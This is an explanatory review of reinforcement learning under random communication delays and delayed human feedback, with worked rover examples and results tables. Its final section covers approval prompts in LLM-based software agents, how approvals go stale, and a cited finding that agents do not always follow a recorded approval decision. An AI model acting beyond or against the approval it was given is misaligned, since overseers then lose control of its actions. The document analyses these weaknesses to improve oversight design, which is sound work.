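In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Bouteiller, Ramstedt and colleagues measured the delays between a computer and a flying robot that communicated over WiFi. Most were short, but a few lasted up to a second. For *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, Wikman, Proutiere and Broman recorded long series of WiFi delays in a university library and an office. Consecutive delays tended to be similar, so slow responses clustered together. Many simulations instead draw each delay independently.

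### A report that arrives after a newer one

Suppose a report stamped step 3 reaches the rover at step 7, after a report stamped step 5 has arrived. If each report gives the rover's exact cell, the older one cannot change what the rover should do, because the cell at step 5 and the two commands sent since then determine the probabilities for the rover's current position. The older report is useful only for learning.

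If the reports are noisy or incomplete, the problem is partially observable and the older report can change the best action. Suppose the wheels never slip, and at step 3 the rover was equally likely to be in cell 2 or cell 3. Its sensor reports the correct one of the two possible cells 80 per cent of the time, and the sensor's errors are independent.

| Step | Report for this step | Command | Belief without the older report | Belief with it |
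|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "cell 2", arrives at step 7 | forward | 2 (0.5), 3 (0.5) | 2 (0.8), 3 (0.2) |
| 4 | none | stay | 3 (0.5), 4 (0.5) | 3 (0.8), 4 (0.2) |
| 5 | "cell 3" | forward | 3 (0.8), 4 (0.2) | 3 (0.94), 4 (0.06) |
| 6 | none | stay | 4 (0.8), 5 (0.2) | 4 (0.94), 5 (0.06) |
| 7 | none | to be chosen | 4 (0.8), 5 (0.2) | 4 (0.94), 5 (0.06) |

"Cell 2" at step 3 and "cell 3" at step 5 both imply that the rover is now in cell 4. Together they raise the probability of cell 4 to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With γ = 0.9 and long-run values averaged over the belief, "forward" is worth sending only if this probability is above about 0.91, because moving forward from cell 5 leads into the pit. The rover should therefore stay if it has only the newer report, and go forward once the older one arrives. If the older report had been "cell 3", the two reports would have cancelled out,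 leaving even odds between cells 4 and 5.

All this depends on the time stamp. If the rover treated "cell 2" as its current position, its estimate would be off by at least two cells.

### Methods that use only the newest state

When states are fully observed, the agent can discard any report that arrives after a newer one. Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021), in *Revisiting State Augmentation methods for Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Delays*, keep the newest state, the step at which it arrived and the queue. They pad the queue with blanks so that a neural network's input always has the same length. With four actions and delays of up to ten steps, the queue adds 40 numbers to the input, whereas a table would need a separate entry for each of about a million possible queues.

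Nath and colleagues tested their agent on Acrobot, Mountain Car and Cartpole, with delays drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 steps, and report near-optimal rewards. They present the agent's not needing the delay's value at each step as an advantage. But the number of filled places in the queue equals the age of the newest state, so the agent still needs time stamps.

DCAC, the method of Bouteiller and colleagues, adds the delays themselves to the agent's input and changes how it learns from stored records. A critic can learn faster from several steps of reward at a time, but the stored steps come from an older policy that may have chosen different actions. The delay makes it possible to correct this, because a new action cannot affect what the agent observes until some steps later. DCAC works as follows:

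1. Take a stored augmented state and the records that follow it.
2. Let the current policy choose an action for that state, and write it into the queue of the next record in place of the old action.
3. Repeat this for each later record, leaving the observed states, delays and rewards unchanged.
4. Stop before the first record that a replaced action could have influenced.
5. Add up the rewards along the way and the critic's estimate for the last augmented state.

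Suppose an old policy always sent "stay", the current one always sends "forward", and a command takes three steps to affect a reading. The next two readings would have been the same under either policy, so the program only has to replace "stay" with "forward" in the queues to make the old records as useful as new ones.

Bouteiller and colleagues prove that the rewritten records have the same probabilities as records made by the current policy, and that using n steps of reward multiplies the critic's error by γⁿ. With five steps and γ = 0.99, which they use in their experiments, this factor is 0.95, and such a small reduction in error can hardly explain a large improvement. A more likely reason is that the last augmented state is close to the point where the new actions take effect, which makes their value easier to estimate.

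For a more realistic test, they ran MuJoCo tasks with delays sampled from their WiFi measurements and time steps of 20 milliseconds. DCAC clearly did better than augmented SAC. On HalfCheetah only DCAC made real progress, and on Ant every method failed. Both ends of the link used time stamps to discard any observation or command that a newer one had overtaken. This removed almost everything that took longer than 80 milliseconds, so capping the delays at that length had no visible effect.

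### Acting as if the longest delay always applied

The conservative agent in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* holds every state until the longest possible delay has passed. If the longest delay is 20 steps, a state that arrives after two steps waits in a buffer for another 18. The agent then faces a constant delay of 20 steps and can use any method designed for constant delays.

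This gives up a lot of fresh information. Suppose the delays are independent and equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20 steps. The probability that none of the last m states has arrived is

(1 − 1/20) × (1 − 2/20) × … × (1 − m/20),

which is about 3 per cent for m = 10. The newest state that has arrived is on average only 5.3 steps old, but the conservative agent acts on one that is 20 steps old.

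The paper combines this agent with belief projection and tests it on six MuJoCo tasks. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is SAC without a delay, it averaged 0.91, 0.81 and 0.48 for maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The next best method averaged 0.63, 0.47 and 0.37. The results were close to those of belief projection under a constant delay equal to the maximum, as expected, because the two problems are identical. On HalfCheetah they still differed by up to 22 per cent, which indicates how much such scores vary by chance.

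The conservative agent did not always score highest. In the pole task with delays of up to 20 steps, it scored 567, while step-by-step prediction scored 934. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, step-by-step prediction scored 68 on that task at a constant delay of 20. Fresher states or details of the code may explain the difference between 934 and 68. However, under the paper's ordering rule, the age of the state in use can never fall, so the competing agents may have had little fresh information.

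In another experiment in the paper, the step-by-step predictor balanced the pole less well when it ignored time stamps and used states in the order they arrived rather than the order they occurred. The difference grew as the maximum delay increased.

Waiting for the longest delay becomes impractical if a few reports take extremely long. The paper suggests choosing a shorter limit that nearly all reports meet and reusing the previous state when a report arrives later. A designer has to know how the delays are distributed to set that limit.

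### Rolling the belief forward again

Karamzade and colleagues handle partially observable problems, where overtaken reports can still matter. They build on Dreamer, a program that learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions, and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. The model can move its belief forward by one step either from the last action alone or from the action and a new observation. The method makes use of this at every step:

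1. Store each new observation under the step on its time stamp.
2. Go back to the saved belief from just before the earliest observation that was still missing.
3. Move forward to the present one step at a time, using the observation wherever one has arrived and the action alone elsewhere.
4. Choose an action for the resulting belief, and save the belief from just before the earliest observation that is missing now.

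For the rover, this means going back to step 3 and calculating the last column of the table above. The buffer needs to hold at most D_max observations.

Updating only the present belief would not be enough when an observation arrives late. Suppose the agent needs to know whether a bell has rung an odd or even number of times, and each observation shows whether it rang at one step. While one observation is missing, odd and even may be equally likely. When it arrives, the agent cannot get the answer by combining it with that belief, so it has to go back to the other observations.

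Training takes place in the delayed environment. The program waits until all observations from an episode have arrived, then trains the world model on them in the right order. It also stores the delays so it can reconstruct what the agent could have believed at each step and train the policy on that. The remaining mismatch is that observations keep arriving in use but not in the sequences Dreamer imagines.

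The table shows average returns on four of the six MuJoCo tasks, with delays drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 or 0 to 20 steps. "Encoding" is an earlier method for random delays, and "stacked" is Dreamer taking recent observations as one large input instead of using the filter.

| Task and delays | DCAC | Encoding | Dreamer, stacked | Dreamer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0–10 | 3,841 | 4,189 | 1,960 | 4,985 |
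| HalfCheetah, 0–20 | 2,145 | 4,243 | 1,045 | 2,959 |
| Hopper, 0–10 | 2,395 | 2,374 | 2,694 | 2,251 |
| Hopper, 0–20 | 6 | 1,707 | 2,982 | 1,714 |
| Humanoid, 0–10 | 1,063 | 552 | 522 | 1,854 |
| Humanoid, 0–20 | 112 | 546 | 418 | 856 |
| Swimmer, 0–10 | 41 | 122 | 347 | 347 |
| Swimmer, 0–20 | 34 | 118 | 348 | 350 |

The filter helps most on Humanoid, whose observations contain by far the most numbers. On HalfCheetah, Encoding scores 43 per cent more than Karamzade and colleagues' method at the longer delays, although they describe their method as consistently better than the earlier ones. On Hopper, the stacked version is the best of the four. On Swimmer, both versions of Dreamer do equally well, so their advantage over the other methods there comes from Dreamer, not the filter.

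These tasks are fully observed, so a report that arrives after a newer one should add no information. The better test is Meta-World, where the agent controls a simulated robot arm using only camera images. With delays of about 20 steps in episodes of 50, the filtering agent pressed a button in 91 per cent of episodes and reached a target in all of them. An agent that treated the newest image as current succeeded in 12 and 25 per cent of episodes, respectively. But with delays of 0 to 5 steps, this simpler agent pressed the button more often, in 99 per cent of episodes against 90. An agent that stood still until a new image arrived failed at nearly every task except closing a drawer.

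Even this does not measure how useful late reports are, because Karamzade and colleagues did not compare the filter with an otherwise identical one that discards any observation arriving after a newer one.

### Delays that differ from those in training

A network's delays may differ between training and use. Karamzade and colleagues trained agents on delays of 0 to 20 steps and tested them on delays of 0 to 10, 10 to 20, and close to 10. Shorter delays should make the task easier, and with the filter, performance improved greatly at shorter delays and stayed stable at longer ones. DCAC and the stacked version gained little from shorter delays, and the stacked version became much worse at longer ones.

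All the test delays were within the range the agents had trained on. A harder test used a filtering agent that had trained without delay and then faced delays of 0 to 10 steps. On HalfCheetah it scored 2,642, against 4,985 for an agent trained with the delays, but on Humanoid the scores were close, at 1,809 and 1,854. The filter can be added after training because the world model predicts one step at a time and the time stamps show how many predictions are needed. DCAC, by contrast, has a fixed-length queue and cannot handle delays longer than the queue allows.

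The filter's weaknesses are those of any step-by-step prediction. Its errors can accumulate, and the computation for each decision grows with the longest delay.

### Commands that run at an unknown time

Time stamps show how old a reading is, but not when the next command will take effect. ACDA, a method by Wikman and colleagues, therefore sends a table of actions with one row for each possible arrival time. When the table arrives, a small program at the motors picks the matching row and carries out its actions in order unless a newer table arrives.

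Suppose the rover's latest reading is cell 3 and it will keep moving forward until a new message arrives. The row for a one-step delay would start with "forward", since the rover will be in cell 4 by then, and the row for a two-step delay would start with "stay", since it will be in cell 5. To fill in a row, the agent has to guess which actions the rover will take before the message arrives. ACDA assumes that the previous messages take as long as the new one, which is a good guess when delays change slowly.

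Wikman and colleagues replayed their WiFi delays in MuJoCo, with 5 per cent noise on the actions. With the library delays, ACDA's best average return on HalfCheetah was 8,369, twice that of the next best method. On Humanoid, ACDA's was 5,606 and the next best method's was 2,867. The constant-delay methods in this comparison always had to act at the worst-case delay. When Wikman and colleagues also let them assume a shorter delay that the real delay sometimes exceeded, ACDA had the best result in only 15 of 25 cases. Part of ACDA's lead in the first comparison therefore came from holding the constant-delay methods to the worst-case delay.

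A controller can also fail because its learned model is wrong about which action runs when. *Mind the Execution Gap* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports two forms of this problem in controllers trained without a delay. TD-MPC2 simulates many sequences of future actions and picks the best, but sends only the first action and plans again at the next step. If messages are late, the motors run a different sequence from the one it chose. DreamerV3 updates its memory from each new observation and its own last command. If a different action ran, it attributes the result to the wrong action.

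With TD-MPC2, the agent sends its whole plan and labels each action with the step it is meant for. At every step, the motors use the action for that step from the newest plan that has arrived. The next table gives average returns on three tasks, scaled so that the return of TD-MPC2 without any disturbance is 1.

| What the controller sends | Random delay | Bursts of delay | Lost messages | Reordered messages |
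|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| First action, repeated if nothing new arrives | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Whole plan | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| ACDA's table of actions | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

An action from an old plan is thus much more useful when it was chosen for the current step rather than an earlier one. ACDA scored only 0.41 without disturbance, so its low scores come from learning these tasks less well, not from the delays.

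Sending the whole plan can also hurt performance. On a walking task, it raised the return of a controller trained without delays from 290 to 790 under random delays, but lowered it from 194 to 84 under a constant delay of three steps. A plausible reason is that the later actions in each plan are chosen as if the first ones will run, but under a constant delay the first ones always arrive too late. For a controller trained at a constant delay of two steps, sending the whole plan lowered the return at that delay from 512 to 39. Wen and colleagues suggest that such a controller already compensates for the delay, so the buffer compensates a second time.

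With DreamerV3, the motors sent back a receipt showing which action had run. This raised returns by 13 per cent of the undisturbed level under random delays and by 19 per cent when messages arrived out of order, but made little difference under constant delays. The receipts were less useful when they arrived one or two steps late, and they helped reliably only if the model had been trained on the actions that ran.

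### Missing time stamps and delays the agent causes

All the main methods above rely on correct time stamps, which are easy to provide if the designer controls both ends of the link. Bouteiller and colleagues suggest that the robot send each observation with the time stamp of the command it was running, so that the agent can work out the total delay without a shared clock. None of these experiments tests what happens if stamps are missing or wrong.

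*World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations* (Anand, Anand and Vishe, 2026) comes closest to simulating a varying delay. Its sensors update at different rates, and the world model receives the last value from each. Some models also receive the age of each value, and some of those also receive the time until the next update. Neither addition consistently improved predictions of three MuJoCo bodies. The models receive a history of readings, so they may be able to infer the ages from when the values change. That would be harder if readings also arrived late or out of order.

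The time until the next update did help when the update itself triggered a waiting motor command. Anand and colleagues compared two simulated systems that differed only in when the update triggered the command. The model reproduced 80 per cent of the difference between them with the update time, compared with 33 per cent without it. They also had a planner use the models to control the three MuJoCo bodies, but the update time did not consistently raise returns. They note that it may still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding what to measure.

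Other recent work tries to learn unknown delays from data. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (2026) studies radio network control and trains a recurrent network to predict how late each reward will arrive. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) learns a world model for problems where an action's effect may appear only several steps later. It describes existing methods as still limited when delays are both changing and unknown.

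The experiments also leave out delays that depend on what the agent does. Karamzade and colleagues draw each delay independently, and Wikman and colleagues assume the delay does not depend on the actions sent. Both expect their models to extend to delays that depend on the state. If the rover's signal were weak near the rock, for example, it might choose a longer route with better reception. Replaying measured delays does not test this either. A real robot that flies away from its router makes its connection worse, but the recorded delays in the simulator stay the same wherever the robot goes.

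## Studies of people whose feedback or approval comes late

People who supervise a machine also give feedback late, because they need time to notice what it did, judge it and respond. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put this delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for a trainer who scores an agent while watching it. Their robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so it had begun another 6 to 24 actions by the time a score arrived.

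A time stamp shows when the trainer pressed the button, but not which action the trainer had in mind. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) add in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that a score may refer to a single state or to a whole sequence of states.

Reading the trainer's reaction from brain activity could shorten the delay but would not remove it. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, report that scalp electrodes detect a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after a person sees a mistake and a positive peak 200 to 500 milliseconds after.

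### Matching a score to an action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a method that learns to predict the score a trainer would give each action in each state. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. To allow for the trainer's delay in responding, TAMER divides each score among recent actions, using a probability distribution of response times. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this idea to research on how long people take to respond in visual search tasks.

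If f is the probability density of the response time, and a score arrives at time T, an action that ran from time u to time v receives the share

∫ f(t) dt, for t from T − v to T − u.

This is the probability that the trainer was responding to something that happened during that action. MacGlashan and colleagues ran TAMER with a uniform density, which treats every response time between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely.

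Suppose the rover takes 0.3 seconds per command, and its second "forward" brings it onto the rock at 2.7 seconds. The trainer presses "good", worth 1 point, at 3.0 and 3.3 seconds. The first press could refer to anything between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds, and the second to anything between 2.5 and 3.1.

| Command | Time | Share of first press | Share of second press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 2.1–2.4 s | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
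| forward | 2.4–2.7 s | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| stay | 2.7–3.0 s | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| stay | 3.0–3.3 s | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

TAMER tries to predict this total as the score for that command in that state (*Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, 2019). The "forward" that reached the rock gets the largest share, but more than half of the praise goes to other commands. With actions of 33 milliseconds, each press would be spread over about 18 actions. The errors can even out over many presses, as long as the neighbouring commands vary.

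COACH, a method by MacGlashan and colleagues, shifts each score back by a fixed lag. They set the lag to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, the shortest response time they expected. COACH covers slower responses with an eligibility trace, a running record in which each action typically has 95 per cent of the weight of the action after it. An action 0.8 seconds before the score therefore gets about 40 per cent of the full weight. For the rover, a lag of one step would give the full weight of the first press to the "forward" that reached the rock, 95 per cent to the earlier "forward", and none to "stay".

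Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to neural networks and trained agents in the video game Minecraft. They found that a lag of one step, just over a second, worked, and they note that the right lag depends on the trainer and the task. This lag is not evidence that their trainers took five times as long to respond, because with steps of that length the program could only use lags of zero, about one second, about two seconds and so on.

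There is little evidence on which way of handling the lag is better. In the robot experiment, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. One of the paper's authors did all the training, and MacGlashan and colleagues attribute TAMER's failures to forgetting, not to delay. For example, the trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball. When the trainer later rewarded it for staying with a single press, it moved forward, because TAMER treated that press as a new, lower score for staying.

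### When the agent has changed since the score

A score can go out of date even when it is matched to the right action, because people judge an action partly by what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. Participants rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well.

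COACH treats a person's score as the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s). Here Q(s, a) is the action's long-run value and V(s) is the value of the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 1 and deserves praise. Its advantage falls to about −1 once the agent nearly always takes the best one.

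This matters for any learner that reuses stored scores. Arumugam and colleagues multiply the effect of a stored action by its current probability divided by its probability when it was taken. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, the action counts three times as much. The correction changes the weight of an old score but never its sign, so praise for an early improvement could keep encouraging an action the trainer would now criticise.

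### Simulated trainers who are slow, inattentive or gone

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, made an early attempt to test several human shortcomings together. Their agent trains two neural networks. One estimates the long-run reward Q(s, a) from the environment, and the other predicts the trainer's score H(s, a). The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a).

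Both weights start at 1, but α_h shrinks by 0.01 per cent at every step, so the trainer's influence halves about every 6,900 steps. The trainer mainly helps the agent explore early on, and learning depends increasingly on the environment's reward.

The main experiments used programs as trainers. In an eight-by-eight maze, the simulated trainer gave +1 when a move reduced the distance to the goal, ignoring walls, and −1 otherwise. A second task was to pick up a taxi passenger and drive to a destination. Scores arrived after zero, one or two steps with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but the learner assumed that all three delays were equally likely. Arakawa and colleagues also varied how often the trainer failed to respond and averaged the results of 30 runs after removing extreme values.

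Simply adding the trainer's scores to the environment's reward helped when there was no delay. With the delay, the agent did no better than one without a trainer, as might be expected when only 30 per cent of the scores arrived in time to match the latest move. DQN-TAMER learned best overall. Less frequent scores slowed every method that used them, especially Deep TAMER, which learns from the trainer alone. When the trainer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, but DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment.

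Arakawa and colleagues conclude that their method works even if the assumed delays are wrong, but they tested it with only a small error. The assumed average delay was 1 step and the true average was 0.8, with a maximum of two steps in both cases. In a separate demonstration, a small robot car learned to get through a maze using a real person's facial expressions as feedback, although the program misread about 15 per cent of them.

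### Experts who take over too late

An agent can also learn by copying a supervisor who takes the controls when something goes wrong. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied this with people supervising a simulated car. The experiment gave the supervisors a target for how much error to tolerate, but they also sometimes failed to respond in time or waited to see whether the car would recover. In some cases, they took over when a crash was already unavoidable.

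A late takeover causes a different problem from a late score. The supervisor sees the present situation and may respond to it correctly, but the agent gets no example of what it should have done earlier, and a time stamp cannot supply one. If a supervisor always brakes just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road.

Zhu and colleagues' method, LfDI, tries to infer where the trouble began:

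1. After each takeover, the supervisor rates how late it was on a scale from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that has happened or can no longer be prevented.
2. The program compares short stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover at level 3 must contain more total error than one that led to no takeover at a tolerance of 3 or less.
3. From many such comparisons, it learns a cost for each action in each state.
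4. It trains the car to copy the supervisor where there are examples, and to avoid costly actions everywhere.

The next table shows how often the car crashed or committed another violation that ended the run, such as leaving the road. "Copying takeovers" is a standard method that learns only from the supervisor's actions. "Blaming the last steps" treats the moments just before a takeover as bad and earlier ones as good.

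| Task | Copying takeovers | Blaming the last steps | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The second method does worst on the highway, where it rewards the early mistakes that a late supervisor let pass. LfDI also learned from extra driving runs without a supervisor, with every crash counted as a very late takeover. Without those runs, its highway figure was 50 per cent, so not all of its lead comes from handling delay. With the target levels instead of the supervisors' own ratings, the figure was 58 per cent, so people's rough estimates of their own lateness were useful.

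These experiments compare ways of learning from late takeovers, but do not compare prompt supervisors with slow ones. Zhu and colleagues did so with a simulated human body, using a program as the expert because people find the body too difficult to control. With equal amounts of data, the average reward was 4,165 for short delays, 3,714 for medium ones and 3,343 for long ones. They say that research has largely not addressed late interventions, and their study does not report how many seconds the human supervisors took to intervene.

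### Evidence about the past and instructions for the present

As in the earlier example of the rover's operator, a late answer can serve as evidence about the situation when someone asked the question, or as an instruction for the present one. Once the program matches the answer to the right moment, it stays valid as evidence as long as the task and the operator's wishes don't change, but better matching cannot make an old instruction right for the present. In the two-state switching game, an answer that is correct at one step is wrong at the next nine times out of ten.

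TAMER and COACH treat a score only as evidence. They use it to change what the agent does in similar states later, never as permission for the action the agent is about to take. This suits scores, because "that was good" clearly refers to the past. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi distinguish such critique from action advice, in which the user recommends what to do. Advice such as "go left" seems to refer to the present even when it arrives late. The proofs about agents that ask a mentor for help avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor answers within the same step.

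Late instructions can make a remotely controlled robot fail. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that copies an operator's movements with a delay of as little as 54 milliseconds, compared with about 200 milliseconds for a typical human reaction. When the researchers added a delay to the operator's movements, the share of table tennis balls that the robot returned fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and the time it could balance a ball fell from 7.3 to 1.5 seconds. The robot could still stack cubes, which, unlike the balls, stay in place while an instruction is on its way, but it took 10.1 seconds instead of 7.6.

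### Software agents that pause for approval

Software agents built on language models can run commands, edit files and use online services on a person's behalf. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 such products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while they work.

Most approval requests cover a single command or call to a service, but some systems group related operations, present a whole plan, show proposed changes to a file, or ask for wider permissions. Some systems ask before every action, while others ask only if an action seems risky, matches a list of dangerous commands, or would leave a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. Many offer "always allow" as well as "allow" and "refuse", and a few let the person edit the action or add comments.

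Systems also vary in how much information they show with a request, from only a question such as "Allow this action?" to every line that would change in a file. Wang and colleagues note that requests about single commands, the most common kind, tend to show the least. Someone who answers such a request an hour later may have little information for judging whether the action still makes sense.

While the person decides, the agent pauses, like the waiting agent in the simulations by Walsh and colleagues. Pausing keeps the agent from changing the situation, but other people and programs may still change it. If there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that something relevant to the decision changes, the chance of at least one change is about 5 per cent after five minutes and 45 per cent after an hour.

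Wang and colleagues compare approval systems in six respects: what the person approves, at what level of detail, what triggers a request, how the person can respond, how the system limits requests, and what information it shows. They do not compare how long people take to answer or what changes in the meantime. They are more concerned with fatigue, since a single programming task can lead to dozens of requests. They cite a report from Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut requests by 84 per cent. Having fewer requests also reduces the number of answers that can come too late.

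*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that approvals can outlast the conditions under which people gave them. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a recorded decision does not always determine what the agent does. An approval therefore has to remain appropriate until the agent acts, and the agent has to follow it.

### An action, a plan or a rule

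How useful a reply remains after the situation changes depends on its form. Suppose the rover is stationary in cell 3 and requests instructions. "Forward" still works with probability 0.9, the pit is in cell 6, and the rover can detect which cell it is in. The operator could reply with one action ("forward"), a plan ("forward, forward, stay") or a rule ("go forward until you are in cell 5, then stay"). The table shows what happens if the situation changes before the reply arrives.

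| When the reply arrives | One action | Plan | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | moves to cell 4 (90%) | reaches the rock (81%) | reaches the rock |
| The rover has slid to cell 4 | reaches the rock (90%) | falls into the pit (81%) | reaches the rock |
| The rover has slid to cell 5 | falls into the pit (90%) | falls into the pit (99%) | stays on the rock |
| A new pit has opened in cell 4 | falls into the pit (90%) | falls into the pit (99%) | falls into the pit |

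This comparison is a calculation for an imaginary rover. No study appears to have tested the three forms of answer with people under the same delays.

The single action helps least when nothing has changed, because the rover soon has to send another question, but it commits the rover to only one step. The plan requires fewer questions but relies on the old situation for longer. When the rover has slid to cell 4, the single action happens to be right, while the plan usually sends it one cell too far.

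A plan can also go out of date when the person approves it immediately. If it has 20 steps of one minute each, the approval is 19 minutes old when the last step begins. Wang and colleagues note that approving a whole plan replaces a series of separate requests. The person therefore has fewer chances to notice a change. An agent could restore some of those chances by asking again at certain points in the plan, or whenever a step has an unexpected result.

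The rule works best when the rover has moved, because it refers to the rover's present cell, not the one in the picture. It fails when a new pit opens, because none of its conditions involve pits. A rule keeps working after a change only if its conditions cover that change and the agent can detect it. If the rover saw its position two steps late, it could not apply even this rule reliably.

An operator can also attach conditions to a single action, such as "forward, if you are still in cell 3 and cell 4 is clear; otherwise ask again". With these conditions, the rover would ask again instead of moving in all three changed situations in the table. Santos-Grueiro similarly distinguishes a permission from the facts it depends on, and proposes that the system check both when the action takes effect. Deng and colleagues also say that changed conditions, such as a newly disclosed price, may require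 a new decision.

This protection slows the agent down. If each answer has an independent probability q of arriving while the conditions still hold, the agent has to ask 1/q times on average, which is 1.25 times if q is 0.8 and ten times if q is 0.1. When the situation changes much faster than people can answer, an agent that insists on a valid approval may hardly ever act, and a general rule agreed in advance is more useful.

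Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 21 software agent products let people write rules, usually before the agent starts work. They warn that these fixed rules work less well as the agent gains new tools. "Always allow" is also a rule, but it has hardly any conditions, so it continues to apply after almost any change. Some products state their rules in ordinary language and rely on the agent's language model to follow them, so whether a rule is still applied after a change also depends on whether the model detects that its conditions no longer hold.
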